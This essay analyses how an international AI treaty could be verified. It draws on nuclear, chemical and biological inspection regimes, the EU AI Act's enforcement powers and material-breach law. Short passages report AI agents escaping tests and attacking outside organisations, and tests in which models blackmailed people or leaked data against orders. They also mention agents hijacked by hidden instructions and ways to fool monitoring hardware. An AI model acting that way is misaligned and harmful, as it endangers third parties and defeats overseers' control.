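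An AI treaty could make this duty more demanding by listing the substitutes in advance. The government that owned the 10,000-chip warehouse described earlier could keep the screens off if it claimed the chips were running secret military simulations. It would then have to either show inspectors that the connections between the chips were too slow for training, or let a guarded computer repeat a random sample of the jobs and report whether any was a training run. Without such a list, a government could offer several weak proofs and claim it had made every reasonable effort. No challenge inspection took place in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how two hostile governments would settle such a dispute.

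### The American national security exclusion

The United States went further in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Under Article 1.b, it can exclude any activity, location or information of direct national security significance. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States has sole discretion over this decision, which the department or agency concerned makes. Article 1.c also lets the United States use managed access for national security reasons, which countries without nuclear weapons cannot do.

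American law removes part of this discretion. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, the government may not declare current or former Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance, or open them to the IAEA under the Protocol. American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times. At least every five years, the President must also have the sites open to IAEA inspection assessed for vulnerability to espionage.

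The exclusion does little harm to the nuclear system, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. The IAEA knows and accepts that the country holds undeclared nuclear material. The United States volunteered for inspections largely to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. It also wanted to help the agency develop better ways to find secret programmes elsewhere.

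An AI agreement would depend on checking the United States and China themselves. If it had a similar exclusion, either government could move a banned training run to a military site and refuse inspectors access without explanation. Scher and colleagues avoid a blanket exclusion. Their proposal allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, but even there, chips must be switched off if nobody can verify their use. However, Article III lets each member of the executive council veto the technical body's decisions. The United States or China could veto an order to switch off its own military data centre, so both would have something close to the nuclear exclusion.

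### Espionage through UNSCOM

Managed access assumes that inspectors want only to check compliance. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for other purposes, according to a series of press reports. The Security Council had set up UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government (Gellman, 1999). Annan's spokesman disputed this account of his views the same day (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). Two days later, the Post cited American and UN officials who said that the United States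 had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed (article reposted to a mailing list by Klevnas). The monitoring was partly meant to help the inspectors find hidden weapons.

A second operation was harder to defend. On 2 March, Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and operated in Iraq. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's search for banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*,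 a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM against Iraqi concealment, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had not been told.

Arms Control Today wrote that the January and February reports that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence might have fatally undermined its credibility. Russia and China were already calling for the replacement of its chairman, Richard Butler, who denied that it had given such help. RFE/RL reported that France wanted inspections that did not rely on officials lent by governments. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, employed its inspectors as UN staff.

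The hidden antennas show a risk that also applies to the cameras, network taps and power sensors that AI proposals would install in data centres. A device that one government supplies and another cannot open could contain a second, secret instrument. As a precaution, inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the inspected party pick one at random to take apart. The inspected party could then check for hidden parts without touching the devices that go into use, although it might miss a well-made implant in a chip.

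Staffing is a separate problem. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States and China would each have their own inspectors at the other's sites, so neither would need to infiltrate a neutral agency. Each side would at least know whom the inspectors work for and could watch them accordingly. But a company in South Korea or France would be admitting officials from both countries without its own government gaining similar access in return.

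### The failed bioweapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and site visits. In *Article XII*, Sims (1999) saw a clear political will to finish the protocol before a conference of the parties in 2001. He found the clause on settling disputes largely uncontroversial, with only a few phrases still open.

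In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told delegations in Geneva that further changes could not make the text acceptable. He argued that its measures would do little to expose or deter cheating, because peaceful biological work looks so much like weapons work, and that visits could reveal biodefence secrets and confidential business information. He also objected that the protocol might weaken existing export controls on sensitive biological equipment.

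Mahley's first two objections were hard to meet together. The draft protocol already let a state manage inspectors' access to its laboratories, and protecting secrets more strongly would have made the visits even less likely to catch a violation. More intrusive visits would have exposed more secrets to competitors and foreign governments. The American drug industry already opposed the protocol and had little reason to accept that risk for a system its own government expected to fail.

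Limits on AI chips are better suited to inspection, because inspectors can count chips and compare the totals with sales records. A ban on AI research would be more like the bioweapons protocol, because a permitted experiment and a forbidden one may use the same code, computers and staff. Inspectors would have to read a company's most valuable work to tell them apart. A government could reasonably accept intrusive inspections for a chip limit but refuse them for a research ban, because inspections would do little to enforce the ban.

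### Whether rivals can steal the secrets anyway

A commentary in AI Frontiers proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors read nearly all of each other's company records. It argues that the inspections would reveal little that a determined government could not already get. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs in company chat channels. A foreign government can bribe or coerce them, attack a company's network or hide spyware in hardware before it arrives. The commentary predicts that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would soon leak and its rival's algorithms would catch up.

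The argument is strongest for training methods. A researcher can remember an idea and take it to a new employer, and a company with thousands of staff can't expect to keep a secret for long. An effective slowdown would also make stolen methods less useful, because neither country could lawfully use them in a large training run.

Free access can still do harm even if secrets can already be stolen. A spy sees part of a company's work, risks arrest and may lose access at any time. An inspector with a permanent right to read the code and worklogs could follow every project, including failed experiments that a competitor would then know not to repeat. The commentary does not estimate how much foreign governments have already taken. The exchange may also be unequal, since the country with the better methods gives up more. Scher and colleagues accept that under their own, more restrictive agreement,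 the United States would lose its technological lead and sensitive information might leak.

The case for weights is much weaker. The commentary's list of records for inspectors does not mention them, and they should stay off it. If a foreign state could steal a company's weights, the company should improve its defences before admitting that state's officials. Inspectors could still use cryptographic fingerprints to check that a model was the declared one, and could test it on the company's own machines without taking a copy.

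Customers' files and military projects need separate protection. A hospital that rents computing power has not agreed to let foreign officials see its patients' records, even if those officials could easily get them by hacking. The commentary also suggests that a country denied access could slow its rival by poisoning training data or attacking chips with malicious software. Inspectors who had spent a year working near those chips would know much better how to do this, so if the agreement broke down, both countries could be more exposed to sabotage than they were before it.

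### Waiting for privacy-preserving tools

Privacy-preserving tools would confirm a fact, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the code or data behind it. AI Frontiers describes a common sceptical view that governments will refuse any monitoring that leaks their secrets, and that privacy-preserving tools are years from being reliable. A state could try to defeat these tools by faking workloads, extracting secret keys from the hardware or using lasers to flip bits inside a chip.

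The sceptics are probably right that neither government will let the other's officials read classified files at military sites, so a treaty that covers those sites needs a test that reveals only a narrow answer. They are also right about customers' data, because inspectors rarely need to know what a computing job was about if they can confirm that it was not training an AI model.

Waiting for finished privacy tools before checking anything is harder to justify. Inspectors can already count chips, examine cabling and watch deliveries without reading any code. If a government waits for perfect privacy, AI might advance too far for anyone to enforce the limit. A tool that reveals very little is also risky, because if the inspected party learns to fool it, inspectors will keep receiving reassuring answers and have no other evidence to make them suspicious.

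Governments could start with ordinary inspections of company sites and physical equipment, and keep model weights and customers' files behind whatever technical protection is ready. This would leave a gap at military data centres at first. Both governments would know about the gap and would have to decide whether satellite images and chip records made it small enough to accept.

### What MIRI's inspectors may pass on

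Several articles of Scher and colleagues' agreement protect secrets. Before a monitored training run, a developer must show the technical body its code and data, but staff view the data under supervision and the developer can log who views what. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. After a challenge inspection, they must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and give the executive council only what concerns the agreement. Reports about researchers should keep personal and state secrets confidential as far as possible.

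These rules protect a secret as long as it never reaches the technical body. Under Article X.4, the body shares everything with the United States and China and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If inspectors leave an irrelevant trade secret out of their report, the body has nothing to pass on. But Article IV lets the body demand copies of a model during and after a monitored run. Once it has the model's weights, Article X.4 appears to require it to share them with both countries.

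The loss from leaked weights would usually be limited, because training runs under the agreement's ceiling produce models weaker than the best of 2025. But the technical body can authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and those weights could be very valuable. Keeping the copies at the developer's site, where inspectors could test them, would remove most of the danger.

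Informants have more to fear from Article X.4 than companies do. Suppose that Japan's intelligence service, or an engineer in China, reports a hidden Chinese data centre to the technical body. Article X.2 allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but Article X.4 would give Beijing the whole report. The text does not specify which rule prevails. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention intelligence services' practice of not passing on shared information without the supplier's consent. That would protect the informant but contradict the promise to withhold nothing. The agreement needs an exception for sources' identities and for intelligence about the state that would receive it, or few people will report on either of the two countries that matter most.

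### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, proposes building some treaty compliance into the AI systems themselves. A state's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If this worked, governments could rely less on intrusive human inspections, which would ease what the article calls the "security-transparency tradeoff".

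The proposal addresses a weakness of inspections. A government might use AI agents for cyberattacks or military planning on systems that inspectors will never see. The article cites experiments in which people seeking help with cheating got it more often from AI agents than from other people. An agent also has no career or freedom to lose, and is less likely than a person to report its employer. If agents refused to attack a treaty partner's power grid, for instance, the partner would gain some protection without reading the government's messages.

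The other government would still need proof that the military was using the treaty-following agents. It would have to examine the model, confirm that the military was running that version and rule out a second version without the restrictions. Those checks require access to weights and to sensitive data centres, the same access that the proposal is supposed to make less necessary. Inspectors could use a fingerprint to confirm that an approved model was present on a declared computer, but not to find out what was running on a hidden one.

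The technology is also uncertain. *Treaty-Following AI* makes its claims conditional on solving the technical and legal problems, and cites tests in which leading models blackmailed people or leaked information, often despite direct orders not to. Attackers can also hijack agents with hidden instructions. The article covers agents deployed by states but not those of private companies, which do most frontier AI development. Engineers could also do a banned training run themselves with ordinary software, without involving an agent that might refuse.

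## How treaty access reaches private companies

A treaty on AI would bind governments, but companies own most of the leading data centres, employ most of the researchers and keep most of the records that inspectors would want. In many countries, a company could lawfully turn inspectors away until the legislature passed an implementing law, which turns the government's promises into duties for businesses and individuals.

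The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but inspectors did not begin inspecting its commercial chemical plants until 2000. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the government then needed more than a year to write the detailed regulations. Inspectors could visit American military stockpiles in the meantime. An AI agreement could avoid a similar gap by requiring each state to pass its implementing law before joining.

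### The route of a single request

If the inspection body wanted last month's workload logs from a cloud company's declared data centre, it would normally write to the national authority, the government office that deals with the inspection body. The authority would order the company to produce the logs and would then forward them to the inspection body.

| Stage | What should happen | How it can stall |
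|---|---|---|
| Inspection body to government | The body names the records it needs and sets a deadline | The government disputes that the treaty covers those records |
| Government to national authority | The authority prepares an order | The country has no implementing law, or the law does not cover this type of company |
| National authority to company | The company receives the order | The company challenges it in court, or says that a customer or foreign parent holds the logs |
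| Company to national authority | The company hands over complete records | The company answers late or in part, or has already deleted the files on its usual schedule |
| National authority to inspection body | The authority forwards the records | Officials remove material they call secret, or keep the file for further review |

If each stage took a week, the records would arrive after five weeks, by which time 1,000 H100 chips could have completed a training run above the MIRI ceiling. The company and the government could also blame each other for the delay, and the inspection body might be unable to tell which had caused it.

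A single deadline for the whole process would help because it would give the government a reason to hurry both its own officials and the company. The implementing law should also require the company to preserve its records as soon as the government receives the request. Otherwise, the company could legally delete the logs while officials were drafting the order.

### Euratom inspectors and the three-day court order

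The founders of what is now the European Union avoided most of this route when they created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and deal with nuclear companies directly. Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives them much the same right of access to places, data and people as Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA Statute, but also provides a way to enforce it.

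If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order compelling it. The President has three days to decide. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. In both cases, the national authorities must then give the inspectors access to the places named in the order.

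Article 83 lists four sanctions for companies that break the safeguards rules, in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

The Commission used the third sanction against a German fuel manufacturer, ANF Lingen, in 1990. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), workers left a pallet holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material beside empty containers and forgot about it. Another employee thought the containers on the pallet were empty, relabelled them and sent them to the American parent company. ANF Lingen learned of the mistake from a routine radiation check in the United States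 and informed the Commission the next day.

The Commission placed ANF Lingen under administration from 21 August to 21 December, but only for safeguards matters. The administrators were to help set up a computerised system for tracking material. ANF Lingen sued, arguing that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, though it did not oppose the administration continuing to its end date. The Court of Justice ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end.

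Partial administration could suit an AI company with unreliable records. An outside team could take over the logging of its computing jobs for a few months while the rest of the business carried on. Taking away chips would correspond to the fourth sanction, but companies would probably resist it more strongly because they own their chips, whereas Euratom owns the special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, in its members' civil industries. The Lingen case is also weak evidence of how a defiant company would respond, because the company reported itself and accepted that its controls had to improve.

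Euratom depends on a court whose orders its member states have agreed to obey. The United States and China are very unlikely to accept such a court for AI, but they could still put the three-day limit in their own laws and have their own judges decide. Euratom's safeguards also do not cover nuclear material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment, so an AI treaty that copied them would need separate rules for military data centres.

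### Consent or a warrant in the United States

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the US government must first ask a site's owner or operator for consent to an inspection. The company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it does, officials must seek a warrant from a federal magistrate judge, which they can do without the company present.

This procedure exists because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. The amendment protects business premises as well as homes, and the government cannot set it aside by treaty (*Reid v. Covert*, 1957). In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business who had turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. But it held that the inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a violation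 if officials had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

The 1998 Act sets different warrant requirements for routine and challenge inspections. For a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant and must show that the convention covers the plant and that the inspectors selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

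Routine visits to declared data centres would fit the first procedure well, because a judge could see that the site was on the register and that inspectors had picked it at random. Permanent monitoring would be harder to authorise, because a warrant normally covers a time-limited search and inspectors might stay at a declared data centre for years. Congress could make consent to monitoring a condition of a licence to run a large cluster. It could also argue that AI belongs among the closely regulated industries that officials may search without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), however, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

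Warrants for challenge inspections would be harder to get. Satellite images and electricity data might persuade a judge that a warehouse contained many computers, but perhaps not that the computers used unregistered AI chips. The best evidence might come from a foreign intelligence service that did not want an American court to see it. MIRI's draft gives the state 24 hours to admit inspectors, so officials would have to collect the evidence, write a sworn statement and find a judge within a day. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States would miss the deadline even though its government had tried to comply.

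Drafters can reduce this risk by making the violation easy to describe. If a law banned any unregistered cluster of more than 16 H100s, the government would need probable cause only that a cluster was that large and unregistered. A ban on only certain training runs would require evidence of what the chips were doing, which is often what inspectors are trying to find out.

The 1998 Act made it illegal to wilfully refuse an authorised inspection, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of refusal and up to a year in prison for a knowing violation. At the maximum rate, a year of refusal would cost a company about $9 million, and a day would cost less than one H100 did in 2025. A company training a frontier model could easily pay that, so the threat of prison for its managers would probably be a stronger deterrent.

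The Act also allows the President to deny a request to inspect an American facility if the inspection may threaten national security, and no judge can override that denial. The CWC gives states no such right to refuse. If a law implementing an AI treaty had the same clause, the President could refuse inspections that the United States had agreed to allow.

### The EU's powers over AI providers

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to an implementing law for AI inspections, although it doesn't implement an inspection treaty. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the European Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks.

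Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the information required and the deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes a request.

The AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* requires the Office to consult a board of member states first and allows it to use independent experts. The Commission can request access through the software interfaces that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code.

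The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, greatly expands on that last phrase. It allows evaluators to be given access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state as they use it. They may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning which tests its model will face, but it also leaves the company without a record of what the evaluators looked at or copied. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets the developer log who views the training data.

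The regulation also requires the Commission to check an expert's independence before appointing them. The Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with AI providers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object with reasons but cannot veto the appointment, whereas MIRI's draft lets inspected states veto inspectors.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine for breaching the Act's main rules, for failing to supply information or access, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The Commission can therefore penalise a company for withholding evidence without first proving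 what the evidence would have shown.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if it finds at first sight that a provider has broken the Act and sees a risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. For a company that earns much of its income in Europe, losing those sales could be worse than the fine.

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives officials the right to enter a building or question staff. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 allow on-site inspections, but they apply to AI systems, the finished products that people use. The European Commission's text of *Article 75* puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those built into very large online platforms or search engines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives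 the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority for that work. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lists remote and on-site inspections among those powers. National authorities must help with inspections in their territory.

EU officials can inspect a company's premises to check its chatbot, but they have no right to enter a data centre solely to check how the company trained the underlying model. A treaty that limited training would need to grant that right. It would also have to cover sites outside the EU, where the largest American and Chinese developers do most of their work. The Commission can threaten those companies' European sales, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

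### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this to the news site Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first use to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers.

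One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no exception for simple requests. It requires providers to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines if they do not, so the requests were probably binding despite their title.

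During the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. After these disclosures, in early October, the Commission demanded information from both companies about such attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Virkkunen said in November that companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some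 cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An inspection body would face the same limit, since a company cannot hand over records of incidents it did not notice.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the questions also covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter points out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing use. An AI treaty would need the same capacity, because its limits would depend on the same figures.

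By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not moved beyond written questions, although both companies had disclosed the incidents and answered its requests.

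Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An AI treaty would have to cover research explicitly, because an illegal training run would often take place entirely before release.

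### What a company may decline to answer

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. The Court of Justice defined it in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), after the European Commission questioned a French chemical company about a suspected price-fixing cartel. The Court held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if this helps to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

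*Orkem* concerned competition law, though courts would probably apply the same principle to fines under the AI Act. If they did, the Commission could ask a provider when its agents left the test environment, which systems they entered and who received the alert, and could demand the logs. It could not make the provider say whether it had negligently failed to assess the risk. Inspectors would lose little under this rule, because they need dates, chip counts and files more than admissions of fault. An AI treaty's standard information requests could be limited to these facts and documents.

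American law protects companies even less. A corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege, and an employee who holds its records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that they might incriminate him personally. Individual interviewees have stronger rights over what they say about themselves, but a company cannot invoke those rights.

### Embedded evaluators

Some companies have offered access that no law yet requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

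These pledges avoid several obstacles that governments face. Evaluators invited by a company need no warrant and can start before any legislature has acted. Those who work beside the staff while a model is being developed may also notice problems that a regulator reading documents months later would miss. The arrangement would train people outside the companies to understand frontier AI, and a future inspectorate would need to hire people with that knowledge.

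But a company that gives access voluntarily can also narrow or end it. A regulator cannot fine the company for keeping an evaluator out of a meeting, nor can a judge order it to open a repository. The value of the pledges will also depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they may report a problem to a government without the company's permission. The EU regulation answers some of these questions for the Commission's own experts. The pledges do not bind companies that did not make them, so a developer with something to hide can avoid scrutiny by not making one.

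Governments could build on the pledges by writing the access into law once companies had shown that it was workable. Evaluators mainly assess whether a company's models are safe, but a treaty inspector would also have to establish whether the company or its government was running a project somewhere else.

### National regulators in China

All these models need a national authority that will act against a powerful company, sometimes against its own government's wishes. *A Narrow Path* relies heavily on such authorities. It is a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, whose head, Andrea Miotti, wrote the 2023 draft treaty for a global computing limit. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would license large AI models and could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme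 cases, dissolve companies.

Critics object that a Chinese regulator could not have that independence. In a one-party state, national leaders, local officials and favoured companies can all pressure an agency, which might at first overlook one under-reported training run and eventually hide a whole project. They cite the halted stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group in 2020, when the securities regulator was tough on the company but appeared to be acting on the wishes of the central leadership.

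Local governments could undermine inspections even if Beijing meant to comply. After China adopted its air-pollution plan in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Central inspection teams that bypassed these officials eventually changed this. A province that had attracted a large AI company might similarly warn it before a visit or help prepare its records. The logs in the request described above could then be false before they reached the national authority.

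A treaty may not need politically independent regulators if it requires competence, openness and outside checks. China's civil nuclear regulators work under ministries that the Communist Party controls, yet they cooperate with IAEA inspectors. Party committees inside companies might even help enforce an agreement if the leadership supported it. The nuclear example is limited evidence, though, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil facilities to offer for IAEA safeguards, so inspectors have not had to look for anything its leaders wanted to hide.

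The reply holds when a company or province defies Beijing, because central officials and foreign inspectors would then want the same thing, but it fails if Beijing itself orders the violation. The same problem exists in Washington, where a formally independent regulator might have no authority over a classified military project. Foreign inspectors should therefore be able to take their own readings and get copies of original records directly from companies, and compare both with what the national authority sends.

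## When late or refused cooperation counts as a breach

When a government misses the deadline for handing over a data centre's logs, it may be hiding a training run, protecting an unrelated secret or waiting for a technician to repair a server. These look the same from outside but call for different responses.

A party breaks the treaty's main rule if it trains a model above the limit or keeps chips off the register. It breaks its duty to cooperate if it turns inspectors away, answers late or lies in a declaration, whether or not it is hiding a violation. Inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion even when nobody has broken a rule, for example because a fire has destroyed the logs or a war has closed the road to the site.

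A breach of the duty to cooperate is much easier to prove than any other breach. The state that ordered an illegal training run usually holds the evidence of it. To prove a refusal, the inspection body needs only its own request, the deadline and a record of any reply. Drafters could make refusal a violation in its own right rather than treat it as proof of an illegal run, which would punish some governments for violations they had not committed. A government could not then excuse a refusal by showing later that the site was empty.

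When inspectors cannot reach a conclusion and nobody is at fault, the treaty can require precautions without blaming anyone. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues does this at declared data centres by requiring operators to switch off chips whose use cannot be verified. If a fire destroyed an operator's logs, the operator would temporarily lose the use of the chips, but its government would not be accused of cheating.

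### Material breach in treaty law

A material breach of a treaty can entitle the other parties to abandon it, though most violations do not. Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* recognises two kinds of material breach. A state commits one by repudiating the treaty, which means rejecting it without a lawful ground for leaving, or by violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

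The second definition depends on how important the provision is, not on the size of the violation. If an AI treaty exists to prevent secret training runs, the right to enter a suspected site is very probably essential, because without it the other parties could not rely on the limit. A government that refused a challenge inspection outright would then commit a material breach, even if the building was empty.

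A missed deadline is harder to fit into the definition. A written answer that arrives on the sixth day instead of the fifth breaks the rule, but few governments would accept that it put the whole treaty in question. The case that a delay meets the definition is much stronger if the operator used the extra day to delete records, or if the government is late so often that the right to ask has become worthless. A government that announces it will answer no more requests has come close to repudiating the treaty.

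An AI treaty can define for itself when late or refused cooperation is a material breach, because its own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It could list failures that always count, such as refusing entry after the deadline or destroying records after a request. It could also say that a late answer becomes a material breach only after a second formal notice, or if evidence disappeared during the delay.

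The remedies for a material breach suit an AI treaty poorly. If the treaty has only two parties, the victim may suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator can also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position. A limit on AI training probably qualifies, since each government's restraint makes sense only if its rivals also hold back. But a government that suspends the limit may start training larger models itself. If China refused an inspection and the United States responded by training larger models, the refusal would have led to the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

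The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a party that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after 12 months, either side can start conciliation. In three months, a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could finish about three training runs of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI ceiling. An AI treaty would need its own faster procedure, or at least a clause stating that a suspected training run always counts as specially urgent.

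Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke a breach if it knew the facts and its conduct shows that it accepted the treaty as still in force. A government that ignored ten late answers to preserve good relations might therefore find it harder to call the eleventh a material breach. The inspection body could reduce this risk by recording every missed deadline and stating each time that no party has waived its rights.

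### Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441

The UN Security Council made non-cooperation a material breach in Resolution 1441 of November 2002. *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (United Nations, 2002) reprints the text. In paragraph 1, the Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach of earlier resolutions, in particular for failing to cooperate with inspectors. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in that declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully in" the resolution's implementation would be a further material breach.

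The finding mattered because, on one argument, it could make the use of force against Iraq lawful. The Council had authorised states to use force in 1990 and set the terms of a ceasefire in 1991. Britain had justified military action in 1993 and 1998 by arguing that a Council finding of material breach of those terms could revive the 1990 authority (UK Human Rights Blog, 2016). That argument would give a material breach a larger consequence than it has in treaty law, where it lets other parties suspend or end the treaty.

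The "and" in paragraph 4 could mean that Iraq would commit a further material breach only if it both made a false declaration and failed to cooperate, or that either one would be enough. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel chose the second reading in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) on 7 December 2002, the day before the declaration was due.

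John Yoo, who signed the opinion, argued that the first reading led to absurd results. Under that reading, Iraq could have declared everything truthfully, then barred the inspectors or even attacked them, without committing a further material breach. It could also have opened every site while disclosing nothing. He added that the resolution's purpose was to disarm Iraq, and that an honest declaration was only a means to that end.

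Yoo's examples are convincing about refusals, since paragraph 5 would mean little if Iraq could shut out inspectors without consequence. They are less convincing about false statements, because if any omission was enough by itself, a clerical error in an account of decades of weapons work would have been a material breach. The opinion cites a UN press release that says "any false statement or omission" would count, but that sentence comes from the release's summary, not from the resolution. A narrower reading would have counted an error only if it was deliberate or if Iraq then failed to help inspectors correct it.

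In the draft of a further resolution published by CBS News, the United States and Britain later relied on both halves of the paragraph, alleging false statements and a failure to cooperate.

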